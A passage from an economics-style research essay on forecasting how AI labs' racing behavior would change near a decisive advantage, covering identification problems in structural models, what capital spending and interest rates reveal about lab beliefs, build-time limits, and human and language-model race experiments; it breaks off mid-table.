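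Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that this matters in practice with a model of American farmland, in which owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero, for lack of information. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on resale prices, which reflect what owners think the land will earn over its whole future, and used them to reject the zeros. The old and new versions still gave the same forecast of how land use would respond in the long run to a lasting change in crop returns. But for a rise in the cost of replanting crops, similar to a fertilizer tax, they forecast changes in opposite directions.

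Company valuations might do for AI labs what resale prices did for farmland, but they reflect investors' beliefs, which managers may not share.

Modelers can also learn more from the data by assuming a particular mathematical form for payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that, with one common form, the data are enough to determine how behavior responds to some changes in outside conditions, such as more volatile demand. This works only if the form is right. Similarly, in the two-lab contest, the modeler can infer that R is 2 only by assuming that a lab's chance of winning equals its share of total effort.

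### When rivals respond

The results so far concern single actors, but races have at least two. *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2017) shows that even the response to a known cost may be uncertain once rivals adjust to each other.

In their example, two identical firms decide each period whether to be active in a market. They consider two sets of payoffs. In the first, a firm earns 1.2 if it is active alone and loses 1.2 if both are active, and it pays 0.2 to enter and gains 0.1 when it leaves. In the second, a firm gets zero unless both are active, in which case its payoff depends on who was active before. Both sets of payoffs produce exactly the same behavior. Then the cost of entry rises by 0.25. The table gives the probability that a firm is active.

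| Who was active last period | Before the change | After, if the rival doesn't adjust | After, first payoffs | After, second payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 57.6% | 52.7% | 63.4% | 51.6% |
| Only the rival | 30.5% | 25.7% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
| Only this firm | 84.2% | 87.5% | 98.3% | 83.6% |
| Both firms | 59.5% | 64.3% | 69.2% | 61.2% |

If the rival kept behaving as before, both sets of payoffs would give the same forecast, as the single-actor results imply. When both firms adjust, the higher cost makes entry into an empty market more likely under the first payoffs and less likely under the second. The increase presumably occurs because the higher cost also discourages a firm from entering a market its rival already occupies, which makes getting in first worth more. A license fee for training frontier models could speed up an AI race in the same way if it protected whoever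 had already paid it.

The single-actor results fail here because each firm's behavior is part of the other's situation. When one firm changes its behavior, the other faces a different future, and present choices generally don't determine how it would respond. There are also more unknowns than with a single actor, since this small game can have sixteen different payoffs and the firms' behavior supplies only four numbers. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that the same difficulty affects every forecast of practical interest in games of this type.

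A forecast of how the chip subsidy will affect one lab is therefore reliable only until the lab's rivals react. That might take a few months, or longer if they don't hear of the subsidy.

### Payoffs, players and equilibria can change too

Even if a modeler identified every payoff, the payoffs might not last. In *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique*, a 2015 post on his blog Uneasy Money, the economist David Glasner argued that Lucas's followers were wrong to think their own models were immune to the critique. Those models relied on "deep" parameters, which describe tastes, technology and resources. To estimate these, an economist has to assume that the economy was in equilibrium, with everyone carrying out plans that fit together. If the economy was further from equilibrium in the years the data cover than it is later, the estimates will be off.

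The contest shows how this could happen in a race. Suppose two labs have just come to value the prize at 21 but their effort is still 0.5, because data centers take time to build. A modeler who assumes equilibrium multiplies the effort by four and infers a prize of 2. As the labs take turns adjusting, the same calculation gives 11, then 19, then 21. The modeler would mistake the change in the labs' effort for a rapid change in their goals.

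Deep parameters themselves can also change. A commenter on Glasner's post pointed out that advertising changes tastes and research changes technology. A lab's goals might change when its investors or managers change.

The reply is that parameters need to be invariant only under the change the modeler is studying, just as the kicker's range stays the same when the league adds downs. Another commenter on the post quotes Lucas and Thomas Sargent as conceding that whether a model is structural "is an empirical, not theoretical," question. A modeler could test this by estimating a lab's payoffs separately for a calm period and a tense one and checking whether they match. But the record is so short that the test would probably miss a real difference.

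New players are harder to forecast. If a state takes over a lab and values winning differently but faces the same costs, only some of the lab's payoffs change, and the results of Kalouptsidi and colleagues imply that present choices aren't enough to predict what it will do. If the state replaces all the lab's payoffs with its own and its choices have the same effects, the forecast is that the lab will behave as other state-run labs do in the same position. That forecast requires a record of states running leading AI labs, which barely exists.

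A state could also join the race as an extra competitor. Suppose two labs each value the prize at 2, and a state that values it at 20 enters their contest. In the new equilibrium, the state's effort is about 1.7 and each lab's falls from 0.5 to about 0.09, although the labs still value the prize at 2. A structural model can predict this change, unlike a rule fitted to the labs' past behavior. But the modeler would have to estimate the state's valuation from something other than data about the labs.

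Finally, the same payoffs may allow more than one equilibrium. This problem is separate from the one in the entry game, where Kalouptsidi and colleagues chose equilibria by a fixed rule and still got conflicting forecasts. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms that will later pace and firms that will later race behave identically until they reach the safety threshold, so assuming that firms will stay in their current equilibrium doesn't help a forecaster predict which they will do.

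A structural model is still useful when there is more than one equilibrium, because the modeler can look for policies that leave only one. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a constant hazard, faster progress in safety research leaves pacing as the only equilibrium. Someone who trusted the model could recommend funding safety research without knowing which equilibrium the firms would otherwise have chosen.

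### Assuming less

Modelers often fill the gap in the data by setting the payoff of one option to zero in every situation. In *Identification and Linear Estimation of General Dynamic Programming Discrete Choice Models*, Chou (2016) shows that this apparently harmless assumption can bias forecasts, and offers a way to avoid the assumption. The modeler needs a variable that affects the actor's future but not its present payoff. If behavior changes with that variable, the modeler can infer how much the actor values the future.

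Chou's example is married women's decisions about paid work. In the model, a husband's education and experience affect his future earnings but, given his current income, not the household's present circumstances. Chou used this to forecast what would happen if husbands' earnings grew more slowly. The forecast was that fewer women with below-median work experience would work. With the usual zero in place, the forecast was almost no change.

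For an AI lab, a law that passes now but takes effect in two years might serve the same purpose. If compliance costs nothing until then, any immediate change in the lab's speed reflects its concern for the future. That would help distinguish the short-sighted lab from the forward-looking one. It would show how either lab values a decisive advantage only if the law affected the chance of gaining one.

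A modeler can also forecast a range of outcomes instead of a single one. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) make only mild assumptions, such as that entering a market costs something and that profits rise with demand. They calculate the highest and lowest outcomes that could result from any payoffs that satisfy these assumptions and fit the data.

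Kalouptsidi and colleagues applied this to an earlier comparison of three ways to subsidize exporters. The original study found that subsidies tied to export revenue gave the best return and subsidies for the cost of starting to export gave the worst. They could confirm this ranking under weaker assumptions, but they still had to assume that a firm's scrap value, the amount it recovers when it stops exporting, is the same in all conditions. If scrap values vary, subsidies for starting to export might be the best of the three.

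That assumption would be hard to defend for AI labs. A lab's scrap value is what it could get for its chips, staff and models if it left the race. This would be high in a boom, when rivals are short of all three, and perhaps close to nothing once another lab had gained a decisive lead.

In the two-lab contest, the same approach gives a range of efforts. If the labs come to think that the decisive prize has a 20 percent chance of being real, each lab's effort is

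(1 + 0.2/q)/4

where q is the probability they give it now. If q is between 2 and 10 percent, effort will be between 0.75 and 2.75. If the modeler knows only that q is below 20 percent, effort will be above 0.5, with no upper limit. Even the lower limit depends on leaving catastrophe out of the contest.

These ranges show that, to make the forecast useful, the modeler would have to learn a lower limit on q or, equivalently, an upper limit on how much the labs think a decisive advantage is worth.

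### When a fitted habit is the better tool

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues place their approach in a tradition that goes back to Jacob Marschak, who advised economists to solve well-defined problems with as few assumptions as possible. By that standard, reduced-form calibration is the better choice when the question is about a kind of change already in the data. To forecast how a lab's spending will respond to next year's growth in ordinary revenue, a modeler needs to know how it responded to past growth. Separating q from W would add work and chances for error without changing the answer.

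Part of a fitted rule can even survive a change in the stakes. In the contest, effort is (F + qW)/4. A modeler who watched F vary while qW stayed at 1 would fit the line

effort = 0.25 + 0.25F

If qW then rises to 20, the intercept jumps from 0.25 to 5, and any forecast of total effort is badly wrong. The slope is still 0.25. The modeler would therefore still be right about how much a tax that cut ordinary profit by a given amount would reduce effort. (This relies on the form of the contest, and a contest with a shared risk of catastrophe might not have the same property.)

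Measurement error also favors fitting behavior when the stakes change little. Suppose a modeler knows that W is 100 and that q was 1 percent, but can measure the labs' later beliefs only to within a factor of two. If q rises to 1.2 percent, true effort is 0.55. A flat forecast of 0.5 is slightly too low, while a structural forecast based on a q of 2.4 percent gives 0.85. If q rises to 20 percent, the flat forecast is too low by a factor of ten, while a structural forecast based on a q of 40 percent is too high by a factor of about two. With a measurement error of that size, the structural forecast misses by a smaller factor than the flat one once q passes about 2.4 percent.

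## Which data available before the transition constrain behavior near it?

Companies and investors who expect a decisive advantage from AI act on that expectation before anyone reaches the threshold. A lab that wants enormous computing power in 2030 has to order much of it years earlier, and an investor who thinks the lab will succeed buys its shares now. Present data may therefore contain information about the decisive phase, which is the main reply to Lucas's objection. But spending and share prices mostly reveal qW, where q is the chance of a decisive advantage and W is its value. Forecasts could reveal q alone if the forecasters were sincere and also made the decisions. Construction times limit only how fast a race can speed up, but using them requires no assumption about motives.

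### What long-lived spending implies

Suppose a project costs 100 and ordinary business can return at most 60. A company that goes ahead without expecting a loss must expect at least 40 from another source. If that source is a decisive advantage, the probability of gaining it, q, times its value, W, must be at least 40. W is then at least 80 if q is 0.5, and at least 800 if q is 0.05.

These limits assume that the project secures the whole advantage. If it only raises the company's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, qW has to be at least 160, so 40 is a cautious lower limit. An upper limit would have to come from projects that companies turned down. If a company rejected the same project although it would have secured the advantage, qW must be below 40. But outsiders rarely hear of such decisions, and the company may have rejected the project because it lacked the money or the chips.

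Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The total was $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors require a 15 percent return. Each $100 of equipment then has to earn $40 in its first year, so the 2026 spending has to earn $302 billion in its first year, and the required amount falls by a quarter each year after that.

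For illustration, say that ordinary business brings in only $200 billion in the first year and also shrinks by a quarter each year. That income is worth $500 billion today, which leaves $255 billion for a decisive advantage to explain. (The five companies can't all win. If each thinks it has a 40 percent chance, their chances add up to 200 percent, and a qW of about $128 billion is enough to justify the spending.)

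Fast growth in ordinary business can remove the gap. If every chip still in service earns 20 percent more each year, total income shrinks by only 10 percent a year. That income is then worth $800 billion today, more than the equipment cost, so qW could be zero.

AI revenue has grown much faster than that. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had been rising about tenfold a year and that the trend had continued into the $10 billion range. If a lab with $10 billion in revenue expects another tenfold rise, it can commit $40 billion to computing for next year and expect customer revenue to cover that twice over. The same commitment would suggest a bet on something beyond its customers if the lab expected revenue to stay well below $40 billion. The modeler therefore needs to know what revenue the lab expected when it signed, which is hard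 to guess when revenue changes so quickly.

Wachter and Wachter in fact explain all the spending without a decisive prize. They ask how much more productive AI companies would have to think their equipment has become to justify $2,452 billion of investment from 2024 to 2027, starting from a stock worth $620 billion. In their model, the equipment a company wants rises in proportion to productivity. The company closes the gap in the first year and then replaces what wears out for three more, so productivity must have risen by a factor of

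(2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25)/(1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

A modeler could explain the same spending with a smaller rise in productivity and a positive qW. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge two other possibilities, a bubble and a winner-take-all race in which companies invest as if they will capture market shares that add up to more than the whole market. A race modeler wants to measure the second, but total spending doesn't distinguish it from the other explanations.

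Some of the companies spending on computing capacity rent it to AI labs. Wachter and Wachter base part of their 2027 estimate for Amazon on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use its chips. Amazon can justify building this capacity if it believes the labs will pay, whatever it thinks of their chances of a decisive advantage. The labs' commitments are better evidence of what the labs believe, but they may overstate the labs' expectations, because a lab that goes bankrupt leaves part of the loss to its lenders and the company that built the capacity.

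Spending also reveals expectations only for as long as the asset lasts. Buying a chip in 2026 that will last four years implies little about what the buyer expects in 2035. Long leases imply more, and as of March 2026, Microsoft had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, some starting as late as its 2031 fiscal year. Such commitments might help distinguish firms that will pace from firms that will race, which look the same in Fudenberg and Koh's model until they reach the safety threshold. A firm that planned to run at half speed after 2028 would have less reason to order capacity for 2029, unless it meant to use the capacity for customers or safety research.

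### Prices can reflect events that have not happened

The peso problem is the difficulty of interpreting prices that reflect a possible event when that event is absent from the data. Mexico fixed the peso's exchange rate with the dollar from 1954 to 1976, yet in the years before the rate changed, peso deposits paid more interest than dollar deposits because investors feared a devaluation. In 1976 the peso lost more than a third of its value. An economist with data only from the years before the devaluation might have concluded that investors were passing up a riskless profit.

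If investors see a 10 percent chance each year that a currency will lose 40 percent of its value, they want about 4 percentage points of extra interest. At those odds, there is about a 35 percent chance that ten years will pass without a devaluation, and the extra interest will then look like a mistake. A 20 percent chance of a 20 percent loss would call for roughly the same extra interest, so we can infer only the product of the probability and the loss from it, just as we can infer only qW from a lab's effort.

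No company has gained a decisive advantage from AI, but asset prices may already reflect the possibility, as in the peso problem. A race modeler could then use present prices as evidence of how likely investors think such an advantage is, but couldn't check the implied probability against how often the event occurs.

### Long-term interest rates

In an online post in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer will save less now because they will need the money less later, and people who expect AI to kill them will also save less. Rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so Chow and his coauthors concluded that markets either did not expect transformative AI within that time or were badly wrong.

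*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) tests the link between growth and interest rates. It compares the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia with economic growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years, and it estimates real rates in 89 countries from professional forecasts of inflation. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term rates in both sets of data. However, the paper defines the good AI outcome as world growth above 30 percent a year, which has never happened, so applying the link to AI means extending it far beyond the data.

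Interest rates have one advantage over spending, which is that they can say something about probability separately from value. Suppose that before a thirty-year bond pays out, AI either kills everyone or makes everyone so rich that money hardly matters. The payment is then worth nothing to the bondholder, however good or bad the outcome. If the chance of such an event within thirty years is P, the bond's yearly yield rises by

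−ln(1 − P)/30

A 20 percent chance adds about 0.7 percentage points, and a 50 percent chance adds 2.3.

Wachter and Wachter put the real yield on thirty-year U.S. bonds at 2.7 percent in spring 2026. P is at most 19 percent if the yield would have been at least 2 percent without AI, and at most 40 percent if it would have been at least 1 percent. Nobody can observe what the yield would have been without AI, so this upper limit on P is loose.

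It can also fail altogether, because uncertainty makes people save more, which pushes rates down. In Wachter and Wachter's model, expected long-term growth is about 7 percent a year, but the risk-free interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings new products that people badly want, for example, an extra dollar may still be valuable to a rich person.

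Savers may also not plan the way the theory assumes. Alisdair McKay and Cristina Arellano, economists at the Minneapolis Federal Reserve, doubt that households do, according to *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026). McKay thinks few people who expect a richer economy conclude that they will be richer themselves. Americans are saving unusually little, but Horwich links AI's effect on their spending to gains on shares they already own.

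A further limitation, which matters more for race models, is that bond yields respond to the prospects of savers in general. A company could gain a lasting advantage over its rivals while most people's incomes changed only modestly, and yields might hardly move.

Interest rates would be more informative about competition if savers were competing for control of AI labor, as they are in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. Without this competition, one-year rates in its scenarios are about 3 percent before the technology arrives; with it, they reach 10 to 16 percent. Actual rates are far below that range, so either savers do not expect the technology soon, or they do not expect wealth to determine who controls it.

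### How bonds react to new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) measures how U.S. government bond yields changed around 30 dates, from November 2022 to December 2025, on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. This method avoids having to guess what yields would be without AI.

On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates per year as the real releases. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, a result this extreme would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time, after a correction for testing many bonds at once. For a 30-day window, the figure is 13 percent, which is weak evidence.

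Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts. Around 17 releases, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier, and around 13 it moved later. Yields fell clearly only around the 17 where it moved earlier. The result would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time in the short window and 4 percent in the long one. They also divided the data into three periods, and the direction is the same in each.

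This is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues predicted. Using a standard model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance investors assigned to an extreme outcome (extinction or abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.93 points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly chance of at least 2.93 percent, or about 59 percent over thirty years, and then become less worried or hopeful as AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi find these effects surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

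One explanation is that AI shifts wealth to shareholders, so the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to be poorer even as the economy grows. Caleb Maresca built a model of this kind after *Strategic Wealth Accumulation*, and in it AI can lower interest rates. Another explanation is that the gains go to rich people who save most of them, partly in bonds. A third, suggested in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Kung, Lustig and Paron, 2026), is that faster growth would improve U.S. public finances and make government bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the price of insurance against a U.S. default, which is some evidence against this third explanation.

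Who controls a model may matter too. Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. A race modeler can't tell from yields alone whether investors see closed models as a step toward a lasting advantage.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* whether AI news explains this decade's rise in interest rates. They studied four estimates of the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of this rate have risen by about 1 percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day windows around AI releases, the four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so the releases do not explain the rise. Beliefs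 about AI could still have pushed rates up on other days, for instance when companies announced data centers.

These studies are good evidence that investors respond to AI progress. But to estimate q, a modeler has to choose among explanations that disagree even about whether good news raises or lowers expected consumption.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that a good outcome would raise future profits, a catastrophe would destroy them, and higher interest rates would make all future profits worth less today. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which an AI system wrote except for the preface, adds that investors may buy AI shares as insurance. If an AI takeoff would cost people their incomes, they will pay extra for an asset that would rise in value during one.

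Suppose a share will be worth 100 in an ordinary future and 300 in a takeoff, and that investors value a dollar three times as much in a takeoff. If they think a takeoff has a 5 percent chance, they will pay 140 for the share. A modeler who ignored the higher value of a dollar in a takeoff would infer from that price that investors think the chance is 20 percent.

### What experts and company leaders say

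Stated beliefs could separate q from W, which effort alone can't do. They could also show how much further beliefs could change. If company leaders already put q at 50 percent, certainty would only double qW, and Lucas's objection would matter less.

Estimates of when the transition will happen differ greatly, however. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models, reviews the main forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date by which machines would outperform humans at every task was 2047, while some leaders of frontier labs expect artificial general intelligence within one to four years.

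Wording alone can shift survey forecasts by 10 to 15 years. In the same survey, the median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Forecasts also go out of date quickly. In April 2026, three months after his previous forecast, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

None of these forecasts estimates q. Surveys usually cover when AI will be able to do certain things, not whether the first company to get there will gain a lasting advantage. If a lab's managers think there is a 50 percent chance of such AI by 2030, and a 20 percent chance that its arrival would give the leader a lasting advantage, their q for 2030 is 10 percent. A modeler who used 50 percent instead would estimate W at a fifth of its correct value.

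The people surveyed mostly don't decide how fast labs go either. Their answers would help if managers relied on the same evidence and reached similar conclusions, but the gap between 2047 and the next few years suggests they don't. Asking the managers is better, but they also have reasons to mislead. A chief executive who is raising money benefits if investors think the prize is large and close, and one who is facing a regulator may benefit from making the danger seem distant. Kokotajlo notes that some company researchers he respects expect automated AI research sooner than he does, but he gives this limited weight because many others expect it later.

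A modeler can compare what leaders say with what companies spend. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", most recently for about 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total. That is roughly 22 times the AI sector's yearly output in their model once the sector has fully adjusted to the investment through 2027.

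The investment is therefore much smaller than Amodei's forecast would justify if everyone involved believed it. He may still be sincere, because other people set most of the budgets, chips bought now will soon wear out, and companies can't build as fast as they might like.

### What companies can build in time

How fast labs can add computing power limits their behavior, whatever they believe. In the two-lab contest, effort can rise tenfold within a few moves. But if effort requires computing power, and a lab can at most double its computing power each year, a tenfold rise takes 3.3 years. If the threshold is two years away, effort can't rise from 0.5 to more than 2, however valuable the prize. Deriving such an upper limit from spending and stated beliefs would require an estimate of W.

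Doubling is roughly the fastest growth in Wachter and Wachter's figures. Capital spending by the five companies rose 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 implies a further 98 percent. But spending is an imperfect measure of capacity. Wachter and Wachter use a cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt of data-center capacity and cite another estimate as high as $40 billion. $755 billion buys about 60 gigawatts at the lower cost and about 19 at the higher. Horwich reports that demand from data centers is also raising the prices of memory, steel and electricity, so companies could double their spending without building twice as much.

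The limit applies only to total capacity. A lab could move computing power from customers to research much faster than it could build a data center. If it raised its research share from 50 to 95 percent, as labs do in some versions of Gan's model, effort could nearly double again, from 2 to 3.8. Build times can therefore rule out a sudden tenfold acceleration, but they can't rule out a sudden pause, because slowing down requires no construction.

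AI itself could weaken the limit by the time it matters most. If AI systems found ways to get ten times as much from each chip, research could speed up tenfold without any new data centers. Construction might be slower to change, and McKay doubts that AI's productivity gains will make data centers easier to build. Other technology might still get around the usual obstacles. SpaceX, for example, has set a goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing capacity into orbit each year. A modeler can treat build times as invariant over the next year or two with some confidence, but would need a separate forecast of AI's effect on research to do so for longer.

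| Data source | What it bounds | Assumption needed | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-lived spending | Lower limit on qW | Companies don't expect a loss, and the modeler knows what ordinary profit they expected | Fast revenue growth, a bubble, losses that fall on lenders |
| Projects that companies turned down | Upper limit on qW | The project would have secured the advantage, and the company could have paid for it | Shortages of money or chips, secrecy |
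| Long-term real interest rates | Upper limit on the chance of extinction or abundance | Money is worthless after either, and the modeler knows a minimum for the yield without AI | Saving against uncertainty, valuable new products, savers who don't plan for AI |
| Bond yields around model releases | Whether investors respond to AI news | No other important news regularly arrives at the same time | Competing explanations of the response, if the modeler uses it to infer q |
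| Share prices | The chance of large gains for shareholders multiplied by their size | Investors don't pay extra for insurance, and the modeler knows the effect of interest rates | Hedging against a takeoff, fear of catastrophe |
| Expert surveys | A range of dates for a given capability | Company leaders hold similar views | Wording effects, outdated answers, experts who don't make the decisions |
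| Statements by company leaders | q, and therefore W if qW is known | Leaders are sincere and mean a lasting advantage | Fundraising, lobbying, vague definitions |
| Construction costs and build times | Upper limit on how fast computing power can grow | Building methods and supplies change slowly | AI that improves software or construction; shifts of existing capacity into research |

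## What happens in experiments and simulations when stakes or deadlines change?

Researchers can't yet observe AI developers near a decisive threshold, but they can set up a small artificial race, change its rules and see how the players respond. Two experiments from the summer of 2026, one with people and one with language models, varied the danger of racing. Neither varied the prize, although Lucas's objection is mostly about changes in what people think they can win. Older laboratory games and simulations of a nuclear crisis provide some evidence about deadlines.

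### People in an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play companies in a technology race. They analyzed the choices of 338, because most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules.

Participants played in pairs, and in each round both simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a rival that chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival that chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

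At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it, while a loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. For example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time under a 60 percent maximum faced a 30 percent chance.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered the prediction that people would play more safely under a 90 percent maximum than under a 60 percent one. But participants chose Unsafe an average of 56 percent of the time in both conditions.

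Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent condition, in which participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other two conditions is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and it is not significant after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk and allowing for partners influencing each other. South Africans also made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 and 43 percent of the other two, which had played months earlier. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people responded to the danger at all.

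Players did seem to respond to each other. If a player would have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe after both players chose Safe, the estimated chance rises to about 65 percent after the player chose Safe but the rival chose Unsafe.

The finding in the paper's title, that falling behind leads to unsafe play, is less secure. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead was associated with about 26 percent lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.11) when the analysis excludes players' first moves. After a player's own unsafe move, being ahead was instead estimated to make another unsafe choice more likely. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these analyses in advance, and they caution against treating the associations as causal.

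The experiment suggests that structural calibration does not always predict better. A modeler who saw only the 60 percent condition and fitted a fixed habit of 56 percent unsafe play would have predicted the 90 percent condition almost perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han's own model, in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more, did much worse at its standard settings, where unsafe play falls from 98.0 percent under the 60 percent maximum to 1.9 percent under the 90 percent maximum.

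The model could match the data only if imitation was nearly random. At the standard settings, a player is almost certain to switch to a strategy that earns 50 points more, but at the best-fitting settings the probability is only 62 percent. With imitation that weak, the model would predict little response to most changes.

However, each participant played under only one level of risk, so unlike the people in Lucas's examples, nobody in the experiment saw the rules change. Participants also had only one short game to work out a fairly complicated gamble, while AI developers have years and a strong interest in getting it right.

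### What a larger prize might do

The experiment's payoffs do make it possible to calculate what theory would predict if the prize changed. Fernández Domingos and Han consider four strategies. A player can always choose Safe, always choose Unsafe, start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move.

Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and both players always choose Unsafe. The game lasts nine rounds on average, so each collects 18 points from the rounds and half the prize, with a 10 percent chance of keeping them. The expected payoff is

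0.1 × (prize/2 + 18)

which comes to 6.8 points when the prize is 100. A player who starts with Safe and then copies the rival stays half a step behind to the end. That player never wins the prize but never risks a setback either, and keeps an average of 16.6 points from the rounds. Losing on purpose pays better than tying, so constant unsafe play isn't an equilibrium.

If the prize is above 296 points, or about £6, tying pays better than losing, and constant unsafe play becomes an equilibrium again. Starting safe and copying the rival also remains an equilibrium. Roughly tripling the prize would therefore change the prediction from clear restraint to either restraint or constant unsafe play, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. A rule fitted to play for a £2 prize would not show this change.

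The prediction would be inexpensive to test in an experiment. A closer test of Lucas's objection would announce the larger prize halfway through a longer game, then compare players' later choices with a rule fitted to their earlier ones. Existing tournament experiments give some reason to expect players to respond. Fernández Domingos and Han report that people in these experiments often take more risks when the winner gets more of the total reward, or when they have little chance of winning.

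It is harder to know whether £2 or £6 can stand in for a decisive advantage. Small payments can reproduce the ratio between the prize and ordinary earnings. In this race, the prize was 5 to 11 times what each member of a pair would earn from the rounds if both always made the same choice. An experimenter could raise that ratio to 100, the ratio of W to F in the two-lab contest, by shrinking the round payments.

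The absolute size of the stakes also affects behavior, and small payments can't reproduce it. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002), Charles Holt and Susan Laury asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries, then multiplied the payoffs by 20, 50 and 90. People became more cautious as the real payments grew, but their choices hardly changed when the larger payments were hypothetical. This suggests that people in a £2 race may gamble more readily than they would with large sums.

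But even Holt and Laury's largest payoff was under $350, and the subjects were individuals risking their own winnings. An AI company's managers might take more risk as the stakes rise, because lenders and the public would bear much of the loss. In the artificial race, one player's setback also doesn't harm the rival, so the experiment tests how people trade speed against private risk and gives little indication of how they would respond to a shared catastrophe.

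### Play near a known end

In Fernández Domingos and Han's race, the expected number of remaining rounds stays at four after every round from the fifth on. The race therefore can't be used to study what players do as a deadline approaches.

Economists have studied deadlines using the prisoner's dilemma, repeated a fixed number of times. Suppose that in each round two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Now suppose one player in a ten-round game plans to cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10. If the other player does the same, they each get 3 + 1 = 4 points in the last two rounds. But the other player can get 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting in round 9 as well. The first player can foresee this and has a reason to defect in round 8, and the same reasoning extends back to round 1, so players who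 followed it all the way would never cooperate.

Real players only partly follow backward induction, which predicts defection from the first round. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had 35 people play 25 games of ten rounds each, with a new opponent every game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end and then defected. The first defection tended to come earlier as they gained more experience. Selten and Stoecker explained this with a simple learning rule: a player whose rival defected first becomes more likely to plan an earlier defection in the next game.

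Later studies disagreed about whether experience makes people cooperate less. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) tried to settle this in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by reanalyzing earlier experiments and running new ones with games of four or eight rounds. In all of these experiments, people came to cooperate up to some round as long as the other player did, and in pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience.

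A modeler who watched only the first six rounds of a ten-round game between experienced players would see mostly cooperation. A rule fitted to those rounds would wrongly predict cooperation in the last few rounds, just as a rule fitted to pacing firms fails at the threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

A decisive threshold would resemble the last round of a repeated game if the leader no longer had to fear retaliation after crossing it. Any restraint that depends on that fear might then end before the threshold, the opposite of what pacing firms do.

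The comparison with AI development is limited because players in these experiments learned to defect earlier by playing many games. AI developers will probably go through only one race, and they don't know which round is the last. But if news made the date of the threshold clearer, the race would become more like a game with a known end, and developers' behavior could change even if the prize stayed the same.

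### Language models in the same race

Researchers can make language models play the same race thousands of times under different conditions at little cost. *Humans Are More Diverse* did this with Fernández Domingos and Han's game. The table gives the percentage of unsafe choices at each maximum risk. The first row shows the evolutionary model at its standard settings.

| Player | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
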